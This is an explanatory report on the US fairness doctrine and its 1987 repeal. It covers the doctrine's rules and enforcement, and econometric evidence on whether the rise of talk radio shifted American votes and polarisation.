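# Balance rules and political polarisation: the evidence from the fairness doctrine's repeal, personalised feeds and AI assistants

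## What the fairness doctrine required and what polarisation means

The fairness doctrine was a policy of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations. From 1949 to 1987 it required stations to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. Many people blame its repeal for American polarisation. They argue that the rule had kept broadcasting roughly even-handed, that its repeal let one-sided talk radio and then partisan television flourish, and that audiences who heard only their own side came to dislike the other. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restore the doctrine several times since its repeal, as late as 2019.

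The same argument now comes up about newer media. A personalised feed orders posts or news for each user by predicting what that user will engage with. An AI assistant, a conversational system built on a large language model, answers political questions and summarises the news. Some people want both to be subject to a balance rule, meaning any legal duty on a medium to present more than one side of a contested issue. They cite the fairness doctrine as a precedent, but popular accounts are wrong about much of what it required and whom it bound.

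### The two duties

The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, a 2011 briefing for Congress, gives the doctrine's two duties in words the FCC used in 1964. Every licensee had to devote "a reasonable portion of broadcast time" to controversial issues of public importance, a duty that people who remember the doctrine tend to forget. When it covered those issues, it also had to make its facilities available for "contrasting viewpoints held by responsible elements". A station in a town that was arguing over a new nuclear plant could therefore breach the doctrine by ignoring the argument or by airing only the utility's side.

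Neither duty required equal time. The station chose the issues, decided which opposing views deserved a hearing and picked the people to present them. It could meet its duties through news segments, public affairs programmes or editorials. But according to the Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the leading case on the doctrine, a station had to find opposing material itself if nobody offered any, and pay for it if no sponsor would.

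When someone complained, the FCC asked whether the licensee had acted reasonably and in good faith. According to the Congressional Research Service, it forgave honest mistakes and did not rule on the merits of the competing views. The FCC defined controversial issues broadly, to include pay television, proposals for a national fair employment commission, programmes describing socialist forms of government, and a nutritionist's advice about diet. A station that violated the doctrine might only have to give time to the missing view, but in a serious case it could lose its licence.

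The doctrine was an agency policy, so an agency could end it. The Communications Act of 1934 required the FCC to license stations in the public interest, and the FCC interpreted that phrase to include a duty of fairness, as its predecessor, the Federal Radio Commission, had done as early as 1929. For most of the 1940s the FCC went further and barred stations from editorialising. In its 1949 report on editorialising, the FCC dropped that ban and set out the two duties together, so the doctrine is usually dated to that year.

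Congress made the doctrine's legal status less clear in 1959, when it amended the Act and mentioned in passing an existing obligation to allow discussion of conflicting views. Price's *Fairness Doctrine*, a legal reference entry, treats this as Congress writing the doctrine into law. But in *Telecommunications v. Federal Communications* (1986), a case about whether broadcasters' political duties extended to teletext, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had approved the FCC's power to have such a doctrine without obliging the FCC to use it. If Price's reading had prevailed, only Congress could have repealed the doctrine.

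### Equal time, personal attacks and Red Lion

People most often confuse the fairness doctrine with the equal-time rule, a statute that applies only to candidates for office. A station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer equal opportunities to that candidate's rivals. Since 1959, appearances in newscasts, news interviews and live coverage of news events have not triggered this requirement. The equal-time rule is still in force, unlike the fairness doctrine.

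The FCC wrote the personal attack rule, an offshoot of the doctrine, into its regulations in 1967. It applied when a broadcast on a controversial issue attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group. Within a week the station had to notify the target, send a script, tape or summary of the attack, and offer time to reply. The rule exempted ordinary newscasts and attacks on foreign public figures. A companion rule on political editorials gave a station 24 hours to make a similar offer to the opponents of any candidate it endorsed. Both rules removed the station's usual freedom to state the other side itself or pick a spokesman.

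The Supreme Court considered this right of reply in Red Lion. On 27 November 1964 a small Pennsylvania station, WGCB, carried a fifteen-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book against Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate that year. He said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to answer and the station refused. The FCC ruled that WGCB must give him the time whether or not he would pay. The Court considered that order together with the 1967 regulations, which broadcasters had challenged, and upheld both.

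The Supreme Court's reasoning started from radio interference. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so the government must license some speakers and turn others away. If a hundred people want licences and there are ten frequencies, the Court argued, most of them must stay off the air, and the ten who get licences have no constitutional right to keep the frequencies to themselves. A licence is a temporary privilege, and the government may attach conditions to it and treat the holder as a trustee for everyone who did not get one. On this view, the free-speech rights of viewers and listeners matter most in broadcasting.

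Broadcasters replied that scarcity was ending. The Court cited FCC figures from August 1968 showing that stations and applicants had claimed all 264 commercial VHF television channels in the hundred largest markets, although 84 of the 297 channels in the newer UHF band remained free. It also said that established stations owed much of their advantage to the government's early decision to select them. The broadcasters also warned that stations would drop controversial subjects to avoid the cost of compliance. The Court called this speculative and said it would reconsider if experience proved them right.

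The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Court said explicitly that it was not approving every aspect of the doctrine, and Collins (1975), in *The Future of Cable Communications and the Fairness Doctrine*, pointed out that it had specifically approved only the personal attack and editorial reply rules. The Court also did not extend the scarcity argument to print. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), it unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers.

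As a result, a speaker's legal duties depended on the technology. Geller, who had worked on the government's brief in Red Lion, sorts the law into three models in *The Role of Future Regulation*. A broadcaster is a public trustee, a newspaper is free of both licensing and fairness duties, and a common carrier such as a telephone company transmits what customers send without editing it.

### The repeal

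By the 1980s the FCC opposed its own rule. Its *Fairness Report* (1985) concluded that the growing number of media outlets already gave the public a range of views, and that the doctrine in practice discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. The FCC also suspected that the doctrine was unconstitutional. But it kept the doctrine in place because it could not tell whether Congress had made it law in 1959, and it left Congress to decide what to do next.

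The 1986 appeal ruling removed that obstacle. In June 1987 Congress tried to restore it with a bill that would have written the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. On 4 August 1987, in a case about a television station in Syracuse, New York, the FCC voted 4–0 to abolish the doctrine. Two of the four commissioners were Democrats. Hedblom (1988) reports that the FCC abolished the doctrine on the ground that it unconstitutionally restricted the free speech of broadcast journalists.

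Magarian (2012) attributes the repeal to legislators' and regulators' faith in markets late in the Cold War, and to a change in the Supreme Court's thinking about media regulation that was already visible in Tornillo. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision in February 1989 without ruling on the constitutional question. No court has since decided whether the FCC was right about the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court has never overruled Red Lion.

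The personal attack and political editorial rules lasted another thirteen years. *Joint Statement of Commissioner Susan Ness and Commissioner Gloria Tristani* traces the effort to abolish them to June 1983, when the FCC took up a petition from the broadcasters' trade association. The D.C. Circuit eventually told the FCC to justify keeping the rules even though it had already dropped the doctrine. The FCC did not do so promptly, and the rules ended in October 2000.

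The FCC's *Broadcast Applications and Proceedings; Fairness Doctrine and Digital Broadcast Television Redistribution Control* (2011), a staff order of 24 August, deleted the doctrine's leftover text from the rulebook along with other provisions that no longer had any legal effect. This was an administrative cleanup, though some accounts treat it as the doctrine's real end.

### How far the doctrine reached into cable

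The fairness doctrine's cable provision, *Fairness doctrine; personal attacks; political editorials*, bound the operator of a cable system when it engaged in "origination cablecasting", which FCC definitions confined to programming, other than retransmitted broadcast signals, under the operator's exclusive control. Simmons (1977) describes the same limit. A local cable company that ran its own public affairs channel therefore had to allow reasonable opportunity for conflicting views to be presented there. Accounts of the doctrine differ most over cable television, but the rule's text supports neither the writers who say that the doctrine never applied to cable nor those who imply that it would have restrained Fox News.

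Collins traces this extension to a 1969 FCC order that also required every cable system with more than 3,500 subscribers to originate some programming. The FCC later dropped that requirement but kept the fairness duty for operators who chose to originate programming. Collins already thought the arrangement odd, because the doctrine was justified by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies and cable was expected to offer many channels.

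National cable networks such as CNN and Fox News produce their own programmes and sell them to cable systems across the country, so their content is hard to describe as under a local operator's exclusive control, and the rule placed no duty on the networks themselves. Fox News began in 1996, nine years after the repeal, but the doctrine as written would probably not have governed it anyway. A bolder FCC might have tried to stretch the text, but the Congressional Research Service doubted that a fairness rule for cable or satellite could survive in court, because judges apply a much stricter test to content rules there than Red Lion applied to broadcasting. Any effect of the repeal therefore came mainly through radio and over-the-air television.

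### Kinds of polarisation

"Polarisation" can refer to several things that can change independently. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ideological polarisation is the distance between the policy positions of the two parties' voters, or of their politicians. Sorting means that people's party, ideology and identity become more closely aligned, which can happen without anyone's views becoming more extreme. Persuasion is a change in a person's view or vote in a given direction. People often mistake it for polarisation because it shows up in election results.

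In a hypothetical town of 200 voters, half support a Left party and half support a Right party. On a policy scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), every voter is at either 3 or 7. The Left party has 75 voters at 3 and 25 at 7, while the Right party has 25 at 3 and 75 at 7, so the parties' average positions are 4 and 6. A new radio station then persuades 20 Left voters to switch to the Right party, raising that party's share of the vote from 50% to 60%. None of the 20 changes position on policy. The effect on ideological polarisation depends on which 20 voters switch.

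| Who switches to the Right party | Left party's average | Right party's average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the starting point) | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Twenty voters who stand at 7 | 3.25 | 6.17 | 2.92 |
| Nine who stand at 7, eleven who stand at 3 | 3.80 | 5.80 | 2.00 |
| Twenty voters who stand at 3 | 4.25 | 5.50 | 1.25 |

If the switchers already held right-wing views, the change is pure sorting: the parties' voters end up further apart, although nobody in town has changed their opinion about policy. If the switchers hold left-wing views and switched only because they like the Right party's candidate, the two parties' voters become more alike. The election result is the same in both cases, so a study that finds a shift in votes has found persuasion but has not shown how polarisation changed.

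Feelings toward the parties can also change without any change in votes or policy positions. Suppose that, after the switch, everyone in the town rates their own party at 70 degrees and the other at 40, a gap of 30. If the station then leads the Right party's 120 voters to lower their rating of the Left party to 20, the average gap across the town rises to 42.

### From a rule to a polarised country

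The repeal could have polarised the United States only if four things happened. First, removing the rule must have changed the programming that stations supplied. Second, that change must have altered what people saw and heard, which does not follow automatically, because listeners can change stations and many never tune in to politics. Third, what they heard must have changed their views or feelings. Fourth, those individual changes must have widened the gap between the parties across the country, rather than cancelling out or moving everyone the same way. The chain is similar for a feed or an AI assistant, but supply and exposure are more closely linked because the same system selects the material and delivers it to a particular user.

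Effects tend to shrink along such a chain. If the repeal led a tenth of American adults to hear programmes they would otherwise never have heard, and each became 5 degrees colder towards the other party as a result, the average gap across the country would grow by half a degree. To widen the gap by 10 degrees through their own feelings alone, each of these listeners would have to cool by 100 degrees, the full range of the thermometer. A larger national effect would need a larger audience, or some way for the programmes to affect people who never listened, for instance through friends who did or politicians who feared the hosts.

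## How the rule changed what stations put on air

In the 1980 fiscal year the FCC logged 10,301 fairness complaints and inquiries from the public. It asked the station to respond in 28 of those cases and ruled against the station in six. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984), a study of the doctrine by a journalist and communications lawyer, put a complaint's odds of success at about one in 2,000. If the doctrine changed programming, it did so mostly through what stations did to avoid or settle complaints.

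### What happened to a complaint

The FCC did not monitor broadcasts, so someone outside the agency had to start each case. Between 80 and 90 per cent of "complaints" were telephone calls, which led to no action unless the caller followed up with documents. The FCC also received 1,000 to 2,000 letters in an election year. Staff filed about half of these without a reply. They answered about half of the rest with a five-page form explaining what a valid complaint needed, and few people who received it wrote again.

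The form required complainants to name the station, the date and the time, identify a controversial issue of public importance, justify calling it that, and summarise the view broadcast. The hardest item to provide was evidence that the station had not presented contrasting views anywhere in its overall programming. A station could run an entirely one-sided programme if it covered the other side in another, so a complainant had to follow its output over a long period, and the FCC would not make the station disclose what it had aired. In 1973 the Wilderness Society, an environmental group, complained that ABC had carried commercials for one method of cutting timber and given opponents of that method no time. The FCC dismissed the complaint because the society could not prove that ABC had never aired the other side.

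In 1982 Milton Gross, the FCC official in charge of enforcement, said about complaints against stations, "Of course we make it tough." The FCC did so because it thought stations would switch to bland programming if they had to defend themselves against every angry letter.

When a complaint cleared these hurdles, the FCC asked the station to reply. The complainant could respond, the station had the last word, and staff then decided from the written submissions whether the station had acted unreasonably or in bad faith. Abate, a motorcyclists' organisation, complained that a ten-minute item on motorcycle safety, broadcast by CBS in September 1979, was unfair to opponents of compulsory helmets. Nineteen months later the FCC counted 30 seconds in favour of helmets and 15 seconds against, and could not find that CBS had acted unreasonably. It timed the arguments because it thought that judging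 their quality would intrude on CBS's editing. Complainants could appeal to the commissioners, but Rowan found that they had upheld their staff in all 18 fairness appeals between 1979 and 1981.

A station that lost a fairness complaint usually got a letter of admonition or a request to explain how it would correct the imbalance. In 1980, the San Francisco radio station KKHI ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure to repeal rent controls and apparently none against it. After the FCC rejected its first explanation, KKHI gave the opponents 42 free spots, which satisfied everyone involved.

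The FCC never revoked a licence solely because of the doctrine. It came closest in 1970, when it refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a conservative religious station in Pennsylvania that had aired antisemitic calls. The courts upheld that decision only partly on fairness grounds. WLBT, a segregationist television station in Mississippi, lost its licence because a federal court overrode the FCC, which had wanted to extend it.

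### Why stations gave way

Many owners did not know these odds. According to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade body, some small-station owners thought they could lose their licence over a fairness investigation, and the NAB's pamphlets added to this fear. Defending a complaint was also expensive, even for stations that won. The NAB estimated that even a minor dispute cost $1,000 to $3,000 once lawyers were involved. In the early 1970s KREM, a station in Washington state, spent about $20,000 and 480 hours of managers' time defending its refusal to air a reply to an editorial. Lawyers sometimes advised a station to offer free time even though they thought the law was on its side.

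Organised groups made good use of this. The Media Access Project, a public-interest law firm, said it resolved 90 to 95 per cent of the serious inquiries it received without going to the FCC. In 1982, supporters of a California ballot measure on handguns obtained free time from 70 radio and 10 television stations, usually one free spot for every three or four their opponents had bought. They relied on the FCC's 1963 Cullman decision, which required a station that had sold time to one side of an issue to give free time to the other side if that side could not pay.

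Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the doctrine, since the NAB wanted it abolished and the activists wanted to keep it. But Rowan found that both sides agreed that stations often gave free airtime. The doctrine therefore did put opposing views on the air in ballot campaigns, though they got much less than equal time.

### What it cost to balance a partisan host

Local stations could usually find room for another 30-second spot, but a partisan talk show takes up hours, and the airtime needed to answer it depends on how much reply the law requires. Pienkny (2025) overstates the rule in *From the Dial to the Aisle*, an economics paper on talk radio, by saying that three hours of partisan commentary obliged a station to provide an equal block for the other side. The FCC had accepted a ratio of 5.4 to 1 in a dispute over advertisements on a California oil tax, and Tom Taylor,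 the publisher of a radio newsletter, pointed out in the Pew Research Center's *Is The Fairness Doctrine Fair Game?* (2007) that a station could have aired the opposing views in the middle of the night. Still, nobody could tell an owner in advance what ratio would be enough, and a nervous owner might have planned for a nearly equal split.

Suppose an AM station has six weekday hours to fill. After costs, a popular partisan host bought from a national supplier earns it $500 an hour and music earns $300. A host from the other side draws a smaller audience and earns $50. (All these figures are invented.)

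| What the station airs | Partisan host | Contrasting host | Music | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host, with no duty to balance | 3 hours | 0 | 3 hours | $2,400 |
| Host, with one contrasting hour | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | $2,150 |
| Music only | 0 | 0 | 6 hours | $1,800 |
| Host, with equal balance | 3 hours | 3 hours | 0 | $1,650 |

With no duty to balance, the station makes $600 a day more from the host than from playing records. Each hour of contrasting views costs it $250 in lost music profit, so 2.4 hours a day would cancel the host's advantage. If the station had to air more than that, it would make more money by dropping politics than by balancing it.

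Fear of the regulator lowers the threshold. If the licence is worth $2 million and the owner sees a 1% chance each year of losing it because of the host, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, or about $77 per weekday. One dispute a year on the scale of KREM's would cost about the same. The threshold then falls to 2.1 hours, or to about 54 minutes for a less popular host who earns $400 an hour. A rule that the FCC almost never enforced could therefore keep a marginal show off the air if owners overestimated the danger.

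If the owner drops the host and plays music instead, the host's would-be listeners hear neither side. The station still meets its duty to air contrasting views, because it has aired no view that needs a reply. The separate duty to cover controversial issues should have ruled this out, but the FCC gave stations wide discretion over how to fulfil it. In a town like this, the doctrine works by removing a one-sided programme. Its repeal therefore replaces music with a partisan host, rather than ending a habit of listening to both sides.

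Real stations responded in both ways. Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, describe a California referendum on a bottle-recycling scheme that the drinks industry opposed. The scheme's supporters wired 500 stations to demand two free minutes for every minute of industry advertising. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the industry's advertisements, so their viewers saw neither side's commercials.

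Both responses followed a Democratic Party campaign before the 1964 election. The party monitored right-wing radio programmes and sent stations 1,035 letters demanding time to reply. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later said the aim was to make challenges "so costly to them that they would be inhibited". The party won 1,678 hours of free airtime, and most of the stations carrying Billy James Hargis, the preacher in the Red Lion case, dropped him. WGCB had charged Hargis $7.50 for his quarter-hour and would earn nothing from a free reply of the same length.

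The Nixon White House later put similar pressure on the television networks. An aide, Charles Colson, regularly called or met their executives to complain about coverage, using the threat of fairness challenges. In 1973, after a meeting at the White House, CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches. Its chairman denied that anyone had intimidated him. CBS resumed the analysis a few months later, when a memo about the meeting leaked.

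### Radio formats before and after the repeal

In 1985 the FCC argued that its own doctrine had a "chilling effect", meaning that it led stations to keep quiet about things they had every right to say. It reasoned that a station could meet its duty to cover controversial issues with very little programming, while each extra hour of controversy exposed it to demands for free airtime. A sensible station would therefore broadcast the minimum. The FCC relied mainly on testimony from broadcasters, who wanted to be rid of the rule.

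Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, treated the doctrine as a tax on controversial speech, which implies that stations would air more of it after the repeal. To test this, they took the formats that stations reported to an industry yearbook from 1975 to 1995 and grouped news, talk and public affairs as "information". On AM, information rose from 4.29 per cent of formats in 1975 to about 6.7 per cent in 1987, the year of the repeal, and then to 27.60 per cent in 1995. Music fell from 90.8 to 51.7 per cent of AM formats over the full twenty years.

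The FCC had already dropped another set of programming guidelines in 1981, which called for AM stations to give 8 per cent of their airtime, and FM stations 6 per cent, to non-entertainment programming. Hazlett and Sosa found that this change had little effect on the supply of information, whereas the break in the AM trend around 1987 was statistically significant. They concluded that the doctrine had suppressed the kind of programming it was meant to encourage.

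Defenders of the doctrine reply that more talk radio does not mean more diverse talk. Counting stations by format treats a station that broadcasts one side all day the same as one that stages debates, and the duty to air contrasting views concerned the second kind of programming. The talk that filled AM radio was mostly conservative. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, calculated in 2007 that 91 per cent of weekday talk programming on the five largest owners' stations was conservative. Matzko (2020), in *Talk Radio Is Turning Millions of Americans Into Conservatives*, found that a dozen of the top fifteen talk shows had conservative or libertarian hosts and one had a left-leaning host.

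This reply refutes the claim that repeal gave listeners a wider range of views on each station, but not the claim that the doctrine deterred speech. If the doctrine kept conservative hosts off the air, it chilled their speech, whether or not listeners were better off without them. Anyone who blames the repeal for one-sided radio has to believe that the doctrine had kept those hosts off the air.

The number of talk stations also rose steeply, though databases disagree on how many there were. Pienkny, using reports based on Arbitron's radio audience ratings, counts 127 talk stations at the repeal and 633 ten years later. Another industry database, cited by the Pew Research Center, lists about 360 news and talk stations in 1990 and more than 1,300 in 2007. Such counts depend on which markets a database covers and whether it includes all-news stations. They also exaggerate the change in what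 people heard. In Pienkny's data, the number of talk stations grew nearly fivefold in a decade, but the talk audience grew by only about 38 per cent between 1987 and 1998. Most of the new stations must have shared existing listeners or attracted very few.

### Other causes of the talk boom

At the same time, music was moving to FM, which has better sound. FM overtook AM in total listening in 1979, and the number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995, while the number of AM stations grew by 11 per cent. In the invented budget, suppose that competition from FM cuts the profit on AM music from $300 an hour to $100. Six hours of music now earn $600 a day. The partisan host with a full three hours of balance still earns $1,650, so the station would switch to politics even under a strict reading of the doctrine.

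The FM figures are a rough check on the repeal's importance. The doctrine and its repeal applied equally to FM stations, yet information grew only from 4.64 to 7.39 per cent of FM formats over the whole twenty years. Repeal seems to have mattered only where stations lacked a better use for their airtime. But AM had lost its lead by 1979, and information was still under 7 per cent of its formats eight years later. The loss of music therefore explains why talk grew on AM much better than it explains when that growth began.

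Satellites made national talk shows cheap. Networks had previously sent programmes to their affiliates over telephone lines, which carried one show at a time and were expensive to rent. Producing a talk show locally meant paying for a host, a producer and a call screener. If local production added $200 an hour to the cost of the host in the example, he would earn the station no more than music does, and it would have no reason to hire him with or without a fairness rule. Andrew Schwartzman of the Media Access Project told the Pew Research Center that the falling cost of satellite distribution was the main reason for the rise of national hosts. He had spent years using the doctrine on behalf of clients and was hardly neutral about its effects, but the economics support his explanation. The timing fits it less well. Satellite networks were operating by the early 1980s, but in Pienkny's data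 the talk audience was flat or falling slightly in the five years before the repeal.

The effects of satellites and the repeal may also have depended on each other. The essayist David Foster Wallace argued that the end of the doctrine made a partisan show easier to syndicate (sell to many stations at once), because a station could buy three hours from one side without having to find three hours from the other.

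The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own and relaxed the limits within each market. The Center for American Progress blamed the dominance of conservative talk more on concentrated ownership than on the end of the doctrine. The Act may well have helped a few successful shows spread to more stations, but it cannot have started the boom. Information programming's share of AM radio had already quadrupled by 1995, the last year of Hazlett and Sosa's figures.

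Rush Limbaugh, the most popular conservative host of the period, was on the air before 1987, so the doctrine did not make a show like his impossible. But his national syndication began on 1 August 1988, less than a year after the repeal, and he was on nearly 300 stations by 1990 and 610 by 1993. In *Mount Rushmore*, a dissertation on the rise of talk radio, Rosenwald argues that the format began without politics and became conservative partly because liberal hosts failed to put entertainment first. He rejects the theory that biased executives kept liberals out. On this account, the repeal allowed partisan radio of any kind, and talent and audiences determined which kind stations bought.

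The repeal applied to every American station on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Its timing suggests that it probably contributed to the boom, but the contrast between AM and FM suggests that it was probably not the only cause.

### Right-wing radio under the doctrine

Partisan radio had boomed once before, while the doctrine was in force. Engist, Matzko and Merkus (2024), in *Conservative Talk Radio and political persuasion in the US, 1950–1970*, digitised archival lists of the stations that carried Hargis and two other conservative hosts, Carl McIntire and Clarence Manion. The three shows spread rapidly in the early 1960s, and McIntire's was on more than 400 stations by 1964. Clogston (2016), in *The Repeal of the Fairness Doctrine and the Irony of Talk Radio*, reports that in 1964 Fred Cook, the journalist in the Red Lion case, counted at least 6,600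 right-wing broadcasts a week on more than 1,300 radio and television stations. Cook was writing for the Democrats' campaign at the time, so his total may be too high.

Engist and colleagues compared how counties voted before and after one of the shows arrived. The Republican share of the vote hardly moved beforehand and rose afterwards, which suggests that the shows were not simply following an existing swing. ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024), a summary by the data archive that supplied the election results, puts the average gain for Republican candidates for the House of Representatives at almost two percentage points. Matzko, one of the three researchers, wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the gain reached 3 per cent within two congressional elections and later partly faded. The smaller figure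 may be an average over the period and the larger one a peak.

These shows could thrive under the doctrine because the hosts paid the stations in cash, so a small rural station earned income without having to sell advertising around the programme. The doctrine threatened that arrangement only when somebody demanded a free reply. Under the Cullman decision of 1963, opponents who could not pay had a strong claim to a free reply, and stations soon learned from the Democrats' letters how often such claims might come.

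Matzko blames the decline of these programmes in the later 1960s on this kind of government pressure. McIntire's 1984 testimony to the FCC fits poorly with that timing. He said he had still been on 610 stations in July 1973, when WXUR, his Pennsylvania outlet, went off the air. He was asking the FCC to abolish the doctrine and had a strong reason to exaggerate his losses, but if his figure is roughly right, the network of the most prominent of the three hosts kept growing for years after the campaign against him began.

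## What talk radio did to votes and attitudes after 1987

The repeal applied to every station, leaving no unaffected group to compare against, so researchers who study its effect on voters compare places. If talk radio moved voters to the right, voters in counties where people heard a lot of it after 1987 should have moved further right than voters in counties where people heard little.

Comparing votes in counties with more and less talk radio does not show whether talk radio changed them. Stations bought Rush Limbaugh's show where they expected people to like it, so a county where talk radio boomed may have been turning Republican already. Researchers need differences in talk radio listening that are unrelated to where a county's politics were heading. To find them, they have tried using old audience ratings, commuting times, stray FM signals and hills.

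### Counties with little talk radio in 1980

Pienkny starts from 1980 listening figures for 152 radio markets, which cover 576 counties and about two-thirds of the population. In some of these markets, talk stations already had a large share of the audience, so a new show had to compete with established hosts. Talk radio had more room to grow where its share was small. Pienkny therefore uses the 1980 share to predict how much talk radio would grow, then checks whether counties with more predicted growth moved towards the Republicans.

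Economists call a variable like the 1980 share an instrument. An instrument changes people's exposure to a cause, but affects the outcome only through that exposure. Here, that means assuming, since no test can prove it, that a county's talk audience in 1980 had no bearing on its later voting except through the talk radio that arrived afterwards.

The calculation has two stages. The first fits a line to the radio markets:

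growth in talk share, 1980 to 1995 = a + b × (talk share in 1980) + controls + error

Pienkny estimates b at −0.53. If two otherwise similar markets in a state had talk shares 10 points apart in 1980, the line predicts that the lower one would then gain 5.3 points more than the other. The second stage uses this predicted growth in place of the actual growth:

Republican vote share = county's usual level + state's level that year + β × (predicted growth × after 1987) + controls + error

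"After 1987" equals 0 for elections before the repeal and 1 for elections after it. The county term removes permanent differences between counties, and the state term removes swings that a whole state shared. The result is a difference-in-differences estimate. If the Republican share rose from 50 to 55 per cent in a county with high predicted growth and from 52 to 54 per cent in one with low predicted growth, the estimate would be 5 minus 2, or 3 percentage points. The method assumes that, without talk radio, the Republican share would have changed by the same amount in both counties.

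Pienkny reports the results as a gap between the quarter of counties with the most predicted growth and the quarter with the least. After the repeal, the top quarter shifted towards the Republicans by about 4.1 points more than the bottom quarter in presidential elections, 3.9 in Senate elections and 5.8 in House elections. Counties with high and low predicted growth had voted much alike since 1968. The presidential gap opened in 1992 and lasted for about three decades. The House results are noisier, and in a year-by-year analysis only the 2002 gap is clearly different from zero.

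These headline figures come from the version with the most controls. The estimates vary a good deal on the way there:

| Controls, added one after another | President | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| State swings only | 5.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Population density | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Rural share of population | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Share with a college degree | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Income, trade shocks and cancer rate (a proxy for opioid marketing) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

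The presidential estimate falls from 5.8 to 3.3 points when Pienkny allows denser and more rural counties to follow their own trends. Rural America was moving towards the Republicans in these years for several reasons, and the 5.8-point estimate evidently includes some of that movement. But if talk radio was one of those reasons, this adjustment also removes part of its effect, so 3.3 could be too low. Since measured differences between counties can shift the estimate this much, unmeasured ones might too.

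### Arithmetic and satellites

An instrument is useless if it barely predicts exposure. Pienkny's predicts it very well, but partly for a reason that has nothing to do with radio. Growth is the 1995 share minus the 1980 share, so the 1980 share appears on both sides of the first equation. Four invented markets show what follows:

| Market | Talk share in 1980 | Talk share in 1995 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
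| A | 2% | 8% | +6 |
| B | 2% | 12% | +10 |
| C | 10% | 8% | −2 |
| D | 10% | 12% | +2 |

The 1980 share does not predict the 1995 share here, which averages 10 per cent in both pairs of markets. Yet on average A and B grew by 8 points while C and D did not grow, so the fitted value of b is −1. Errors in the ratings have a similar effect. If a survey happened to undercount talk listeners in 1980, the market will appear to grow when a later survey counts them properly.

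Pienkny partly answers this problem by using shares from 1977 to predict growth from 1980 to 1995, since a fluke in the 1980 ratings would not affect the 1977 figure. The slope weakens only to −0.43 and the presidential results hardly change. Pienkny also repeats the exercise for three music formats (contemporary hits, middle-of-the-road and easy listening). The same arithmetic applies to them, but their predicted growth is unrelated to Republican voting, so arithmetic alone did not produce the shift in votes.

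A slope of −0.53 also means that markets with little talk radio only partly caught up. By Pienkny's coefficients, counties in the top quarter for predicted growth began with roughly 11 points less talk listening than counties in the bottom quarter and then gained about 6 points more, so in 1995 they would still have been about 5 points behind. The counties classed as most exposed were therefore probably hearing less talk radio than those classed as least exposed.

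This measure of exposure makes sense only if the older talk stations stayed out of partisan politics. Rosenwald says most of them did, but a talk station could replace its local host with Limbaugh in 1989 without changing its format. Listeners in a county full of such stations would have heard plenty of conservative talk, even though the county's measured growth was zero.

Satellites made national shows cheap, which encouraged talk radio to grow in the same places where Pienkny predicts growth. Pienkny's estimates therefore combine growth that the repeal caused with growth that satellites would have caused anyway. This does not matter for the effect of talk radio on votes, since listeners hear the same show in either case.

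With the same method, Pienkny also attributes to talk radio an extra 2.8 deaths a year per 100,000 people from alcohol, drug overdoses and suicide, a rise of about 12 per cent. Pienkny suggests that conservative hosts may have encouraged distrust of doctors and psychiatric care. Another possible explanation is that counties with little talk radio in 1980 went into a decline that the controls miss. That decline could also have changed their votes, which is a reason for caution about the findings on voting.

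### Long drives and few stations

Two other studies focus on places where people had little else to listen to. Xiong (2024), in *Political Talk Radio and Rural Conservatism*, notes that many Americans hear the radio mainly in their cars and that FM music stations were the main competition for AM talk. A commuter with an hour's drive and one FM station should therefore hear more of Limbaugh than someone with a short drive or a dozen music stations. National election surveys from 1994 and 1996 support this. Among 1,657 respondents, extra miles of driving raised the chance of listening to political talk by more in counties with few FM stations than in other counties.

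Xiong combines the two facts in a triple difference. Suppose that after 1988 the Republican share in long-commute counties rises by 5 points where FM stations are scarce and by 2 points where they are plentiful, a difference of 3. In short-commute counties it rises by 3 and 2 points, a difference of 1. The triple difference is 3 minus 1, or 2 points. Subtracting the short-commute difference removes any general drift to the right in places with few FM stations. The estimate would still be biased only if there were a separate trend specific to counties with both long commutes and few stations.

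In elections from 1978 to 2000, Xiong's estimate is 2.3 points without controls. It falls to 1.9 points with controls for population, income, race and education, and to 1.0 point after further adjustment for each state's swings and for its voting habits in each kind of election. The effect is somewhat larger in presidential races than in others, as one might expect from a host who talked mostly about national politics. When Xiong keeps only closely matched counties, discarding about 87 per cent of the data, the estimate rises to between 5.6 and 6.7 points. The estimates are all in the same direction but differ in size.

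Xiong also examines the rural shift that complicates Pienkny's estimates. After 1988, wholly rural counties moved towards the Republicans by 3.9 points more than wholly urban ones. The difference was 5.7 points where commutes were long and FM stations few, and 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the remaining counties. If talk radio explains this pattern, Pienkny's control for rural trends removes some of radio's effect from the estimates. But rural counties with long commutes may have been changing for other reasons, such as the loss of nearby jobs. Xiong's main result holds after controlling for manufacturing employment and union membership, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

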